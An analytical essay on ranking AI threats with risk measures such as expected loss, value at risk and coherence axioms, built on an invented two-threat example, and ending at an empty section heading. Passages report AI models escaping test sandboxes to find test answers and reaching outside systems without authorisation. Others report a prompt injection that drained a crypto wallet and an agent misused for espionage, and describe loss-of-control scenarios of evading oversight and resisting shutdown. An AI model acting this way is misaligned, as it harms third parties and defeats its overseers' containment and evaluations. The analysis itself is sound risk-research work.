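# Choosing a risk measure for ranking AI threats across time horizons

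## The two threats and the example used to compare them

A risk measure is a rule that turns a range of possible losses into one number, where a higher number means a worse risk. Banks and insurers use risk measures to decide how much money to keep in reserve. Analysts can also use them to rank threats in order of priority, but two sensible measures can rank the same two threats in opposite orders. This happens most easily when one threat causes moderate losses nearly all the time and the other almost never causes a loss, but causes an enormous one when it does.

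Artificial intelligence now poses two such threats. Criminals and spies are already causing losses by attacking AI agents and by using agents to attack other people. Agents are AI systems that take actions through software, such as sending payments or running code, with little human direction. Some researchers also fear that a future AI system could pursue goals that neither its makers nor its users intended and do harm on an unprecedented scale, though this may never happen.

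### Why rank them at all

Organisations need to know which of the two threats is worse because they have limited money, qualified staff and management attention. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) give similar reasons for asking 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They cite the AI risk framework of NIST, the US standards agency, under which organisations must triage because resources are finite and risks differ in severity. They also cite ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, under which organisations weight each impact by its likelihood and spread their effort in proportion. Organisations that follow the ISO guidance are using the average loss as their risk measure, but other measures are possible.

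People who study AI risk disagree about how to rank the threats. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, contrasts a study that recommends making catastrophe from superintelligence a significant research priority with another that recommends spending resources on narrower systems rather than hypothetical ones. Some of the dispute is factual, such as how likely a catastrophe is. But two people who agreed on every probability could still disagree about how to weigh a frequent loss against a rare one, and more evidence about AI would not settle that.

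### Agent exploits

The term "agent exploit" covers attacks on a deployed AI agent, attacks that people carry out through such an agent, and intrusions that an agent commits without authorisation. In all three cases, the loss occurs now rather than in the future.

In a prompt injection attack, the attacker places instructions in text that an AI agent will read, and the agent follows them. Such an attack can be very simple. In May 2026, someone posted a message in Morse code on the social network X, and two AI agents, Grok and Bankrbot, treated it as an instruction and transferred 3 billion cryptocurrency tokens out of a wallet. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) puts the loss at $150,000 to $200,000. The case is useful here mainly because its loss has been estimated in dollars.

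The damage from attacks through agents is harder to value in money, because victims often lose information. In September 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, detected a group using its programming agent, Claude Code, to try to break into roughly thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group was very probably sponsored by the Chinese state, that it succeeded in a small number of cases, and that AI did 80 to 90% of the work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers December 2025 to August 2026, and in most of the hacking operations it describes, AI executed or orchestrated the attack. One group broke into a software provider and from there took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. Anthropic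 chose these cases because they were notable, so they don't show how often such attacks happen.

Some incidents involved no outside attacker. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI (2026) disclosed that several of its models, during an internal test of their hacking ability, had escaped an isolated test environment, reached the internet and entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents, which it described on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations. The prompt stated that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. In the most serious incident, the model extracted credentials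 and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed anything.

The two companies interpret their incidents differently. Anthropic considers its own closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (making an AI system pursue the goals people intend). OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the models' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks" and calls the incident a "warning shot". For ranking, both incidents belong with the agent exploits, because the intrusions have already happened and any harm from them falls in the present. Whether they are also early signs of a larger threat depends on the time horizon.

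Rooprai and Saini (2026) write in *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* that these incidents and a similar one at Meta caused no reported damage. That does not rule out a loss, since investigations and repairs take paid hours. There may also be legal costs. In early December 2026 the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, with possible fines of up to 3% of yearly sales, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

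A handful of incidents, most without a dollar figure, is not enough to estimate yearly losses from agent exploits. The nearest available total is for all cybercrime. In *Global Cybercrime Damages*, Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026) estimate it at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They surveyed 27 earlier estimates, which ranged from tens of billions of dollars to tens of trillions, and built their own from three sources. A US survey of individuals, scaled up to the world, gives about $200 billion in direct losses. A UK government survey of businesses, scaled up likewise, gives another $200 billion in losses and clean-up costs. Spending on cyber defence adds about $100 billion.

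The $500 billion total includes every online fraud and every stolen password, most of which need no AI agent, so it does not measure the loss caused by AI. Watching the total grow would not reveal the AI share either, because Lukosiute and colleagues warn that the data are too incomplete to show an AI-driven increase directly. An extra $100 billion, a rise of 20%, would fall well within their interval. The total itself is also uncertain. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses it only as an order-of-magnitude anchor, and compares it with the $16.6 billion in losses that victims reported to the FBI in 2024, which is about one-thirtieth as much.

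The estimate is more informative about the pattern of the losses. The 2017 ransomware outbreak WannaCry cost $10 billion by the high estimates, which is a fiftieth of the central estimate for one year's cybercrime. The yearly damage comes from a very large number of small and medium-sized events. If agent exploits follow the same pattern, as seems reasonable to expect, some loss is close to certain every year, but its size is uncertain.

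### Catastrophic misalignment

Catastrophic misalignment means very large, possibly irreversible harm from AI systems that pursue goals their makers and users did not intend. The people who fear it mainly imagine systems so capable that humans could no longer correct or stop them, rather than a costlier hack. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), a review with more than 100 expert contributors, discusses the closest scenario as "loss of control". ASIS International, an association of security professionals, summarizes this as a scenario in which at least one AI system operates beyond anyone's control and regaining control is expensive or impossible. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, reports from the same review that such a system would need to be able to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist attempts at shutdown.

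Chin defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global social and political order. He treats existential risks as catastrophic risks that threaten to destroy humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is the clearest example, but a permanent loss of human control over the future would also qualify.

There are no records of losses from a misalignment catastrophe and no victims to survey. Insurers can price house fires because houses burn down every day, and researchers can at least ask cybercrime victims what they lost. Chin complains that writers describe the danger of misalignment in "comparatively vague and *a priori* terms", with few step-by-step accounts of how today's systems would lead to catastrophe. Any probability given for it is therefore a judgement, and expert judgements range from implausible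 to likely enough to worry about. Saeri and colleagues publish percentages for catastrophic outcomes from their 24 risks, but they add that these summarise the panel's beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies.

One threat has many incidents but poor accounting of them. The other has no incidents at all, which makes its real risk much harder to estimate. To see what a risk measure does, however, it helps to set estimation aside for now and assume the probabilities are known.

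### The invented example

To compare two threats, an analyst first has to describe both in the same form, as loss distributions. A loss distribution lists the losses a threat might cause over a stated period, called the horizon, and the probability of each loss. The horizon matters because a threat that is negligible over one year can be serious over thirty. This example uses a one-year horizon and gives all losses in billions of dollars.

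| | Loss in the year ($ billion) | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Threat A (agent exploits) | 50 | 0.90 |
| | 200 | 0.09 |
| | 1,000 | 0.01 |
| Threat B (catastrophic misalignment) | 0 | 0.995 |
| | 10,000 | 0.005 |

All the figures in this example are invented. The 50 does not come from the cybercrime estimate, and the 0.005 is not a forecast. The numbers are round so that readers can check the arithmetic by hand, and they reflect only the general pattern of each threat. Threat A causes losses every year, which are usually moderate but very large in one year out of a hundred. These losses are annual totals, not losses from single attacks. Threat B has a 199 in 200 chance of causing no loss and a 1 in 200 chance of causing a loss ten times as large as Threat A's worst case.

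The threats are also independent, so knowing how one turned out gives no information about the other. The chance that Threat B strikes in the same year that Threat A reaches 1,000 is therefore the product of the two probabilities, 0.01 × 0.005, or one in 20,000. Treating the threats as independent keeps the calculations short, but real threats from AI might well be linked, since the same advances in capability could contribute to both.

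Most risk measures use one of two common ways of reading a loss distribution. The first is to choose an amount of money *x* and find the probability that the loss *L* exceeds it. This is called the exceedance probability at *x*, written P(*L* > *x*). The exceedance probabilities for the two threats are as follows.

| Level *x* ($ billion) | Chance that A exceeds it | Chance that B exceeds it |
|---|---|---|
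| 0 | 1 | 0.005 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.005 |
| 200 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.005 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0 |

Threat A is more likely than Threat B to exceed any given level below 1,000, but only Threat B can exceed levels from 1,000 up to just under 10,000. The ranking would be easy if, at every level, the same threat were at least as likely as the other to exceed it. Since neither threat meets that condition, the ranking depends on which levels in the table one cares about.

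The second way does the reverse, going from a probability to an amount of money. The 95% quantile is the smallest loss *x* for which the chance of losing *x* or less is at least 95%. Threat A loses 50 or less with probability 0.90, which is too low, and 200 or less with probability 0.99, so its 95% quantile is 200. Threat B's 95% quantile is 0, because it loses nothing with probability 0.995. Its quantile is 0 at every level up to 99.5% and 10,000 above that. In finance, a quantile of losses is usually called value at risk.

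A risk measure takes the whole distribution and returns one number, so even crude rules qualify. Ranking by the largest possible loss puts Threat B first, with 10,000 against Threat A's 1,000. Ranking by the most likely loss puts Threat A first, with 50 against Threat B's 0. Few people would defend either rule, because the first ignores how improbable the worst case is and the second ignores the worst case altogether. The serious candidates use more of the distribution, but each still determines how much a loss of 10,000 with probability 0.005 counts.

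### What the dollar figures leave out

Measuring both threats in dollars makes them comparable but leaves out a lot, most obviously deaths. Lukosiute and colleagues exclude deaths from their cybercrime total, along with stolen intellectual property and lost trust in digital systems, because these are harder to estimate. Leaving out deaths matters far more for misalignment, where mass death is a large part of what people fear.

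One could convert deaths into money, but the answer then depends heavily on the rate. The severity scale that Saeri and colleagues gave their panel counts more than 1 million deaths as catastrophic, and also more than $100 billion in financial loss. Equating the two thresholds gives a rate of $100,000 a death, though Saeri and colleagues did not intend them as an exchange rate and caution that the anchors at each level may not be equivalent. Threat B's 10,000 would represent 100 million deaths at that rate, but 1 million at $10 million a death.

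A dollar threshold on the same scale does little to separate the two threats. On the central estimate, ordinary cybercrime does $500 billion of damage a year, five times the panel's financial threshold for a catastrophe, yet the world carries on because the damage is spread across a great many victims, most of whom recover. The table of losses does not show recovery. It would list a $10 trillion loss as 10,000 whether the world recovered within a generation or people never regained control of their own affairs.

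## The case for ranking by expected loss

The expected loss of a threat is its average loss, calculated by multiplying each possible loss by its probability and adding the results. The expected losses of the two invented threats, in billions of dollars a year, are as follows.

- Threat A: (0.90 × 50) + (0.09 × 200) + (0.01 × 1,000) = 45 + 18 + 10 = 73
- Threat B: (0.995 × 0) + (0.005 × 10,000) = 50

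Threat A ranks first, with an expected loss of 73 against 50 for Threat B. Most of Threat A's expected loss comes from ordinary years, and the one year in a hundred with a loss of 1,000 adds only 10. All of Threat B's expected loss comes from a catastrophe that will probably not happen. The two threats would tie if the probability of that catastrophe were 0.0073 instead of 0.005, so 0.0073 is Threat B's break-even probability under expected loss.

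Ranking a possible catastrophe below a routine cost strikes many people as a mistake. Even so, there are good reasons to rank this way.

### Adding up and averaging out

Expected losses can be added across threats, which few other risk measures allow. The two threats have a combined expected loss of 73 + 50 = 123, and this would still be true if one threat made the other more likely. An organisation can therefore give each threat to a different team and add up their estimates. It can also split agent exploits into payment fraud and data theft without changing the total.

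Banerjee and Raju (2026) rely on the same property in *CENTRY*, which proposes a system for monitoring the risk of an AI product while it is in use. They define that risk as the expected magnitude of harm, divide it among the product's data, hardware and models, and give each a risk budget. They call the division approximate, because the components interact and someone has to decide which component to assign the resulting harm to. They also have to assume that the expected loss is finite, which is false for some distributions with very fat tails.

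Averages also make sense for anyone who faces many decisions. A government facing 1,000 independent threats, each just like Threat B, should expect about five to strike in a year, and the chance that none will is below 1%. Its total loss will probably be near 1,000 times 50, so 50 is a sensible planning figure for each threat.

This argument is much weaker for a single threat. Threat B will cause a loss of either 0 or 10,000, never close to 50. If the harm is irreversible, there may also be no later decisions to average over. A defender of expected loss therefore needs an argument that works for a single decision.

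### Expected money and expected disutility

Expected utility theory offers an argument for ranking by expected loss. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences between gambles meet a few conditions ranks the gambles as if they had given every outcome a number and compared the probability-weighted averages. For losses, that number is the outcome's disutility, meaning how bad it is. One condition is transitivity, which means that if X is worse than Y and Y is worse than Z, then X is worse than Z. Another is independence, which requires that if X is worse than Y, then a coin toss between X and Z is worse than a coin toss between Y and Z.

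The theorem supports averaging disutility, which is equivalent to averaging dollars only if each extra billion lost is exactly as bad as the one before. That is hard to believe for very large losses. A country carries on much as before after losing 1% of its wealth, but not after losing all of it.

A steeper disutility function can represent this. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016), a review of how people and regulators treat large disasters, describes a common form in which the disutility of *d* deaths is *d* raised to a power γ. When γ is above 1, each further death adds more disutility than the last. The same form works for dollars. The table applies it to the two threats. The units are arbitrary, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

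| γ | Expected disutility of A | Expected disutility of B | Ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain expected loss) | 73 | 50 | A |
| 1.1 | 117 | 126 | B |
| 2 | 15,850 | 500,000 | B |

The ranking reverses at a γ of about 1.08, where the curve is almost a straight line. So people who object that averages ignore catastrophe have a fair point about averages of money, but they can still rank by an average of something other than money.

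Scores no longer add once the disutility is curved. With γ at 2, the two threats together score 523,150, which is 7,300 more than the sum of their separate scores, so teams can no longer score threats separately and add the results. Someone also has to choose γ, and raising it from 1.05 to 1.10 is enough to reverse the ranking. It is hard to imagine evidence that would settle the choice between two values so close together.

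### Estimating and auditing the number

Expected loss is also practical because people can estimate it in parts and check one another's estimates. In the debate about AI companies' safety limits, this reasoning goes back to Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024). *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* argued that limits on risk can use the same units, such as expected deaths or dollars of damage, for threats as different as cyberattacks and biological weapons. A company could then hold both to the same level of risk and allocate its safety resources consistently. If it sets a separate limit for each dangerous capability, it may accept far more risk from one than from another without noticing.

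Koessler and colleagues treat an expected value as one possible form of risk limit, and they observe that regulators concerned with deaths more often set several pairs of probability and severity. They also want risk estimates to inform decisions without determining them, partly because the estimates are so unreliable and partly because a company that must stay under a limit has a reason to estimate low. Anterola and colleagues credit their paper with a stronger recommendation, that expected harm be used as the natural measure of misuse risks.

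Anterola and colleagues turned the idea into a working formula. For each type of attack,

expected harm = *N* × *P* × *h*

where *N* is the number of attempts in a year, *P* is the probability that an attempt succeeds and *h* is the average harm when it does. For stolen passwords and hijacked accounts, they put in 80 million attempts, a success rate of 0.10 and $10,000 per success, which gives $80 billion a year. The harm due to AI is the difference between this calculation with AI and without it, summed over all types of attack. For a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in April 2026, they estimate $67.9 billion a year if anyone could use it.

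One advantage of expected loss over a verdict such as "high risk" is that a reader who distrusts an input can change it and recalculate the total. For example, about 73% of the $67.9 billion total comes from common, low-skill attacks, where AI also helps the defenders. If defensive AI cancelled three-quarters of that part, the total would fall to $30.7 billion.

The inputs are weak, though. Most are the researchers' own judgements, and they chose the baseline figures to sum to the $500 billion estimate for all cybercrime. Their proposed limit for hacking ability takes effect once a model can complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, and they write that it would stand even if the harm estimates changed. So even in the case that suits it best, the expected-harm model explains why a limit matters but does not set it.

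Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that there is no record from which to estimate the number of attempts, the success rate or the harm. Experts can guess, but nobody can check their guesses against data. Anterola and colleagues therefore describe what a limit for biological weapons would look like but decline to set one.

They drop expected harm entirely for automated AI research, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Such research could speed up progress so much that defences fall behind, and make new models harder to understand and control. But it has no single path to harm that one could break into attempts, successes and damage. It is also unprecedented, and they judge that modelling its paths to harm is "not currently feasible".

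Anterola and colleagues measure the speed of AI progress. Their limit is progress at five times the usual rate or more, for at least three months, caused by a model. The figures come from the companies' own policies. Anthropic's policy refers to twice the usual rate, which over a year yields one extra year of progress. OpenAI's refers to five times the usual rate for several months. Three months at that speed yields fifteen months of progress, also one year extra. To test the limit, Anterola and colleagues used an index that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's models gained 16 points in the 134 days up to Mythos Preview, or about 44 points a year. That is 2.7 times the earlier trend of about 16 points a year, well short of the fivefold limit.

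A company can use a speed limit of this kind to decide when to add safeguards, but not to rank threats, because a ratio of 2.7 cannot be compared with $67.9 billion a year. This is a problem for the case for expected loss, because the method works tolerably for hacking, which resembles Threat A, but its own advocates drop it for automated research, which is much closer to Threat B. The calculation that gave 50 for Threat B was easy only because the example supplied the 0.005.

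### Tiny probabilities of enormous losses

The worry so far has been that expected loss gives catastrophe too little weight, but it can also give catastrophe far too much. Any threat, however improbable, will rank first if the possible loss is large enough.

Rheinberger and Treich report that Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, once priced human extinction at $336 quadrillion by valuing 12 billion lives at $28 million each. At that price, an extinction threat with a yearly chance of one in 4.6 million would have the same expected loss as Threat A. Nobody can distinguish a chance of one in 4.6 million from one in a billion. Other writers have argued that Posner's price is much too low, so a ranking by expected loss could depend on who puts the highest price on extinction.

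*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows how hard this is to avoid. A dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket for ten years that works with probability 0.999. He keeps offering new exchanges, each time multiplying the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Each exchange seems worth making, but after 50,000 of them the person holds a ticket for an unimaginably long life that has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and dies that night.

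The philosophers prove that every theory for evaluating gambles must have at least one of three unpleasant features. Applied to losses, they are these:

- **Recklessness.** People should accept a certain loss, however terrible, to avoid an arbitrarily tiny chance of a sufficiently worse one. The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson calls nearly the same property fanaticism.
- **Timidity.** People should sometimes accept a vastly larger possible loss in return for a minute reduction in its probability.
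- **Non-transitivity.** X can be worse than Y, and Y worse than Z, without X being worse than Z.

Someone who wants a ranking can hardly accept intransitivity, since the first threat might then rank above the second, the second above the third, and the third above the first. That leaves recklessness and timidity. Expected loss is reckless whenever losses have no upper limit, but so are many of its rivals, and anyone who rejects it for this reason must accept timidity instead.

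A defender of expected disutility can also choose timidity, by capping the disutility of any outcome. Suppose disutility grows with the square of the loss up to a loss of 10,000 and then stays flat. Threat B still scores 500,000, far above Threat A's 15,850, but no threat with a probability below about one in 6,300 can outrank Threat A, however large its loss. The function deals with both complaints about averages because it is steep where ruin begins and flat beyond it.

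However, the ceiling has the odd consequence that a loss of 10 million would count as no worse than a loss of 10,000. Beckstead and Thomas find this especially hard to accept for suffering, because another year of it does not seem to matter less after many earlier years. They also point out that if value has a limit, the importance of what people do here can depend on how close the universe already is to that limit. They regard it as absurd that helping hundreds of millions of very poor people might then be trivial because things once went well in a distant galaxy. Another option is to discount very small probabilities, as some distortion measures do by reweighting probabilities before averaging.

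This does little to change the ranking of the two invented threats, because a chance of one in 200 is not small enough for the objection to matter much. It matters more for real threats whose probabilities are very small or little more than guesses, because a large enough stake can then make up for almost any lack of evidence.

### One large disaster or many small ones

Plain expected loss treats one accident that kills 1,000 people as being as bad as 1,000 accidents that kill one person each. Some regulators treat the single large accident as worse. The Dutch nuclear rules, as Koessler and colleagues describe them, cap the yearly probability of an accident with 10 deaths at one in 100,000, and of an accident with 100 deaths at one in 10 million. The permitted probability therefore falls a hundredfold when deaths rise tenfold, whereas under expected loss it would fall only tenfold.

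The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, quoted by Rheinberger and Treich, argues for giving catastrophes extra weight by comparing three imaginary problems. One has a one-in-a-million chance of killing 200 million people, another has a 50% chance of killing 400, and the third is certain to kill 200. Each has an expected toll of 200 deaths. Sunstein would deal with the one-in-a-million problem first, because he thinks losing 200 million people is more than a million times as bad as losing 200.

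The public mostly does not seem to share that view. If it did, a ranking for public use would have some reason to reflect it. Rheinberger and Treich use "catastrophe aversion" to mean preferring the less spread-out of two distributions with the same average number of deaths. They list 19 results from surveys in which people made such choices on behalf of others. Thirteen show the opposite preference, towards accepting the risk of a large disaster, while three show aversion and three are mixed.

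In one survey, several hundred students chose between reducing accidents that kill one person and reducing accidents that kill 300. More than 70% chose to reduce the single-death accidents, although the reduction in large accidents implied a 10% cut in expected deaths. In a survey of 222 people about the London Underground, 67% thought 25 to 30 deaths in separate accidents were worse than the same number in one accident, and only 20% agreed that the single accident was worse.

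The evidence for aversion is weaker. In one study, 100 of 118 people would sacrifice one person for certain rather than have 100 people each face a 1-in-100 risk of death. When other researchers repeated the question, 42 of 53 people preferred the shared risk. A second study found strong aversion among 22 senior French officials, but their jobs made them responsible for local safety. The third study concerned nuclear accidents, which people dread more than most other accidents.

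Wording can also reverse people's answers. In a problem by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, a disease threatens 600 people, and respondents choose between a programme with a certain result and a gamble with the same average result. 72% chose the certain result when the outcomes were described as lives saved, but 78% chose the gamble when the same outcomes were described as deaths.

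Most respondents in these surveys gave large disasters less than proportional weight, whereas expected loss gives them exactly proportional weight, so the surveys don't endorse expected loss. In a study of road accidents, the estimated γ was 0.84. If that exponent applied to the dollar losses in the example, Threat A would score 35 and Threat B 11, making A's score about three times B's instead of about one and a half times.

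It is also unclear whether the answers express a considered view. In four experiments in *The Risks We Dread*, people rated their fear of a disease, a factory accident or an earthquake that would kill 10, 100 or 1,000 people in their town. Fear rose between 10 and 100 deaths (by 1.4 points on an 11-point scale for the disease in the first experiment) but not between 100 and 1,000. If people fear 1,000 deaths no more than 100, their answers are a poor guide to how much worse 100 million would be. Most of the surveys also used hypothetical choices with fewer than 1,000 people at risk.

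A better argument for extra weight is based on the consequences of a disaster. The US President and Vice President do not fly together, because losing both at once would leave the country without its leaders. Yet the economist Thomas Schelling argued that if one of four planes is defective and nobody knows which, a family of four should all fly on the same plane. Each person's risk is the same either way, but if they fly together there is almost no chance that some will be left to mourn the others. Whether it is worse for people to die together than separately therefore depends on what happens to the survivors. An analyst who ranks by expected loss can include these consequences in the loss.

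## The axioms of coherence and whether they fit AI threats

Banks face a similar problem. A bank has to survive its bad years, and its average loss does not show how much money it would need in one. The usual answer has been a quantile of the losses, known as value at risk (VaR), which Föllmer and Weber (2015), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, describe as the most commonly used risk measure in practice. In symbols, for any level *p*,

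VaR*ₚ*(*L*) = the smallest *x* for which P(*L* ≤ *x*) ≥ *p*.

| Level | VaR of Threat A | VaR of Threat B |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 200 | 0 |
| 99% | 200 | 0 |
| 99.5% | 1,000 | 0 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 10,000 |

The ranking reverses just above 99.5%. At 95%, Threat B scores 0, the same as a threat that could do no harm, and it would still score 0 if its possible loss rose from 10,000 to 10 million. Föllmer and Weber warn that considerable risks beyond the threshold can go unnoticed in this way.

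Raising the level to 99.9% solves the problem for Threat B but not for threats rarer than one in a thousand. At any level, VaR also has the defect that threats combined can score higher than the sum of their separate scores. Suppose two AI developers independently pose threats identical to Threat B. At 99.5%, each has a VaR of 0. But the chance that neither catastrophe happens is 0.995², or about 99.0%, so the two together have a VaR of 10,000. A regulator who checked the developers one at a time would find nothing to guard against. At 95%, the same thing happens with eleven developers. Threats A and B also show the defect, since at 99% they score 200 and 0 separately but 1,000 together.

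VaR has the advantage that a few extreme observations barely affect an estimate of it. Cont, Deguest and He (2011) prove in *Loss-based risk measures* that the measures they study cannot combine this robustness with convexity, a property that makes diversification reduce risk. They suggest that a clearing house might reasonably prefer robustness because it recalculates its members' deposits frequently. For Threat B, however, VaR is unstable. If the threat's probability rose from 0.0050 to 0.0051, its VaR at 99.5% would jump from 0 to 10,000.

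### The four axioms

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four axioms that a measure of risk should satisfy, and called measures that satisfy all four "coherent". The axioms below are written for losses, and ρ(*L*) is the score that a measure gives to a loss *L*.

| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | If *L*₁ ≤ *L*₂ in every outcome, then ρ(*L*₁) ≤ ρ(*L*₂) | A loss that is never smaller never scores lower |
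| Translation invariance | ρ(*L* + *c*) = ρ(*L*) + *c* | A certain extra loss of *c* adds exactly *c* to the score |
| Positive homogeneity | ρ(*λL*) = *λ*ρ(*L*) for *λ* ≥ 0 | Doubling every loss doubles the score |
| Subadditivity | ρ(*L*₁ + *L*₂) ≤ ρ(*L*₁) + ρ(*L*₂) | Two losses together never score more than the sum of their scores |

VaR satisfies all of these except subadditivity. Expected loss and the largest possible loss satisfy all four. Those two measures rank the invented threats in opposite orders, so coherence alone cannot determine the ranking. It can only rule out some measures, and it should be used this way only if the axioms make sense for AI threats as well as for bank capital.

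Monotonicity is the easiest axiom to accept. If one bank loses at least as much as another in every outcome, it needs at least as much capital, and the same reasoning works for any kind of harm. But monotonicity does not help rank the two threats, because Threat A causes the larger loss in most years and Threat B does in a few.

### A certain loss with no reserve to pay it

Translation invariance applies to a bank's score because the score is the money the bank must hold. A known extra bill of 10 therefore raises the score by 10, and 10 already in the vault lowers it by 10.

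In *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, Majumdar and Pavone (2017) tried to apply the axioms to robots. They imagined a Robot Certification Agency to give translation invariance a meaning. The agency makes the owner of, say, a driverless car pay a deposit large enough to convince it that the owner can cover any damage. They also had to add their own axiom that all costs are measured in money.

A deposit makes sense for agent exploits, where the victims are mostly companies and customers whom money can compensate. It is close to meaningless for catastrophic misalignment, because nobody could set aside $10 trillion, and if people had permanently lost control of their affairs, there might be nobody to pay it out. The axiom is sometimes too strict even in ordinary finance, since uncertain interest rates mean that a dollar saved today has no fixed value later. *Cash Sub-additive Risk Measures and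 Interest Rate Ambiguity* (2007) proposes a weaker rule, under which an extra loss of *c* that is certain to happen adds at most *c* to the score.

The requirement that everything be measured in money can also be disputed. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), which applies risk measures to fleets of AI agents in finance, keeps a coherent measure for extreme losses but rejects converting different kinds of harm into a common unit. Without one, an analyst cannot add a dollar loss to a number of deaths.

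A risk measure used only for ranking has to meet a weaker condition than one used to set a reserve. Adding the same certain loss to both threats must leave their order unchanged. This is a useful test even when nobody holds any money. Squared disutility, which put Threat B far ahead in the case for expected loss, fails it. If the world were certain to lose a further 11,000 for some unrelated reason, squared disutility would put Threat A first. It is hard to see why that extra loss should make catastrophe matter relatively less, so the fault seems to lie in the disutility function.

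### What counts as zero loss

Anyone scoring a loss first has to choose a baseline to measure it from. If the choice of baseline shifts both threats' losses by the same amount, translation invariance guarantees that the ranking stays the same, but the ranking can change if one threat shifts more than the other. Suppose that criminals without AI agents would have caused 30 of Threat A's loss every year anyway. If we count only the additional harm, Threat A's possible losses become 20, 170 and 970, and its expected loss falls from 73 to 43. Threat B, at 50, then ranks first.

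*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) sets zero at the value people would get if no agent were deployed. It rejects the best achievable result as a reference point because an AI system can fall short of it and still do a lot of good. It also rejects the worst achievable result because a malicious system would aim for that, whereas the usual fear is of a system that does damage as a by-product of pursuing something else.

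A zero is not enough to separate a broken vase from a catastrophe, so they add a second reference point, "orthogonal value", which is the value of a course of events that has nothing to do with human preferences. They illustrate it with Minecraft, a computer game in which players build things out of blocks. If a program filled the game world with random blocks, it would destroy the city a player had spent years building. The result would still be better than the worst case, which they imagine as a city of giant spiders for a player terrified of spiders.

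Writing *V*₀ for the value with no agent and *V*⊥ for the orthogonal value, they call performance *V* catastrophic to degree η if

*V* ≤ η*V*⊥ + (1 − η)*V*₀.

An agent that is catastrophic to degree 1 has in effect undone all the benefits of past and continuing human activity. The worked example is a small grid in which some squares are better than others. In it, *V*₀ is about 7.8 and *V*⊥ is 0, so an agent that achieves 3.9 is catastrophic to degree 0.5.

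This is a better scale for misalignment than dollars, since it measures how much of what people value would be lost. But *V* is an average over everything that might happen, so an agent with a 1-in-200 chance of reducing the grid's value to 0, and no effect otherwise, would be catastrophic only to degree 0.005. Using the definition unchanged therefore means accepting expected loss as the risk measure. An analyst who prefers another measure could keep the definition's zero point and scale, apply them to each outcome separately, and score the resulting distribution. "No agent" also needs interpreting when several companies are deploying agents, because one company holding back would not produce a world without them.

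With this zero, an AI system that does more good than harm has a negative loss. Suppose the systems behind Threat B brought benefits worth 100 in every year without a catastrophe. The expected loss would be −49.5, so Threat B would count as a net benefit. Cont and colleagues argue that gains should not offset losses when the person measuring the risk does not receive the gains. A clearing house, for example, does not receive a trader's profits but may have to pay if the trader loses money and defaults. They therefore replace every gain with 0 before computing the score, which would bring Threat B's expected loss back to 50.

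The public's position is less one-sided than the clearing house's, because people who bear the risk of a catastrophe may also benefit from AI. Ignoring those benefits makes sense when deciding which threat most needs defending against, but less sense when deciding whether to deploy the system.

A risk measure that ignores gains also violates translation invariance. A coin toss between no loss and a gain of 100 would score 0, the same as no coin toss. If a certain loss of 100 is added to both, translation invariance requires their scores to stay equal, so a coin toss between losing 100 and losing nothing would have to score the same as losing 100 for sure. Cont and colleagues keep only the weaker rule that a certain loss scores its face value. They point out that the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's method for setting deposits, which helped inspire the original axioms, ignores gains and so is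 not coherent either.

### Whether twice the harm is twice as bad

Positive homogeneity means that a bank with twice the holdings needs twice the capital. Majumdar and Pavone defend it on the grounds that scaling the losses only changes their units, and a ranking should not depend on whether losses are measured in dollars or cents. But the axiom also applies when the losses themselves change in size. Föllmer and Weber find this questionable even in finance, because it implies that a position safe enough to hold remains safe enough when multiplied by any factor.

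If the world could recover from a loss of 10,000 but not from a loss of 20,000, the larger loss would be more than twice as bad. A defender of the axiom can fairly reply that the table of losses should list the larger loss as, say, 50,000, to include the lost recovery. The difficulty is then how to choose that number.

Shrinking both threats by a factor of a million creates a more awkward case. Threat A now costs $50,000 in most years, and Threat B is a 1-in-200 chance of losing $10 million. A company with billions in profits could sensibly rank these by expected loss and put Threat A first. Its managers might still put the full-size Threat B first for the world, because the world has no larger budget to cover a $10 trillion loss. No measure that satisfies positive homogeneity can produce both rankings if losses are still measured in dollars.

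### Threats that set each other off

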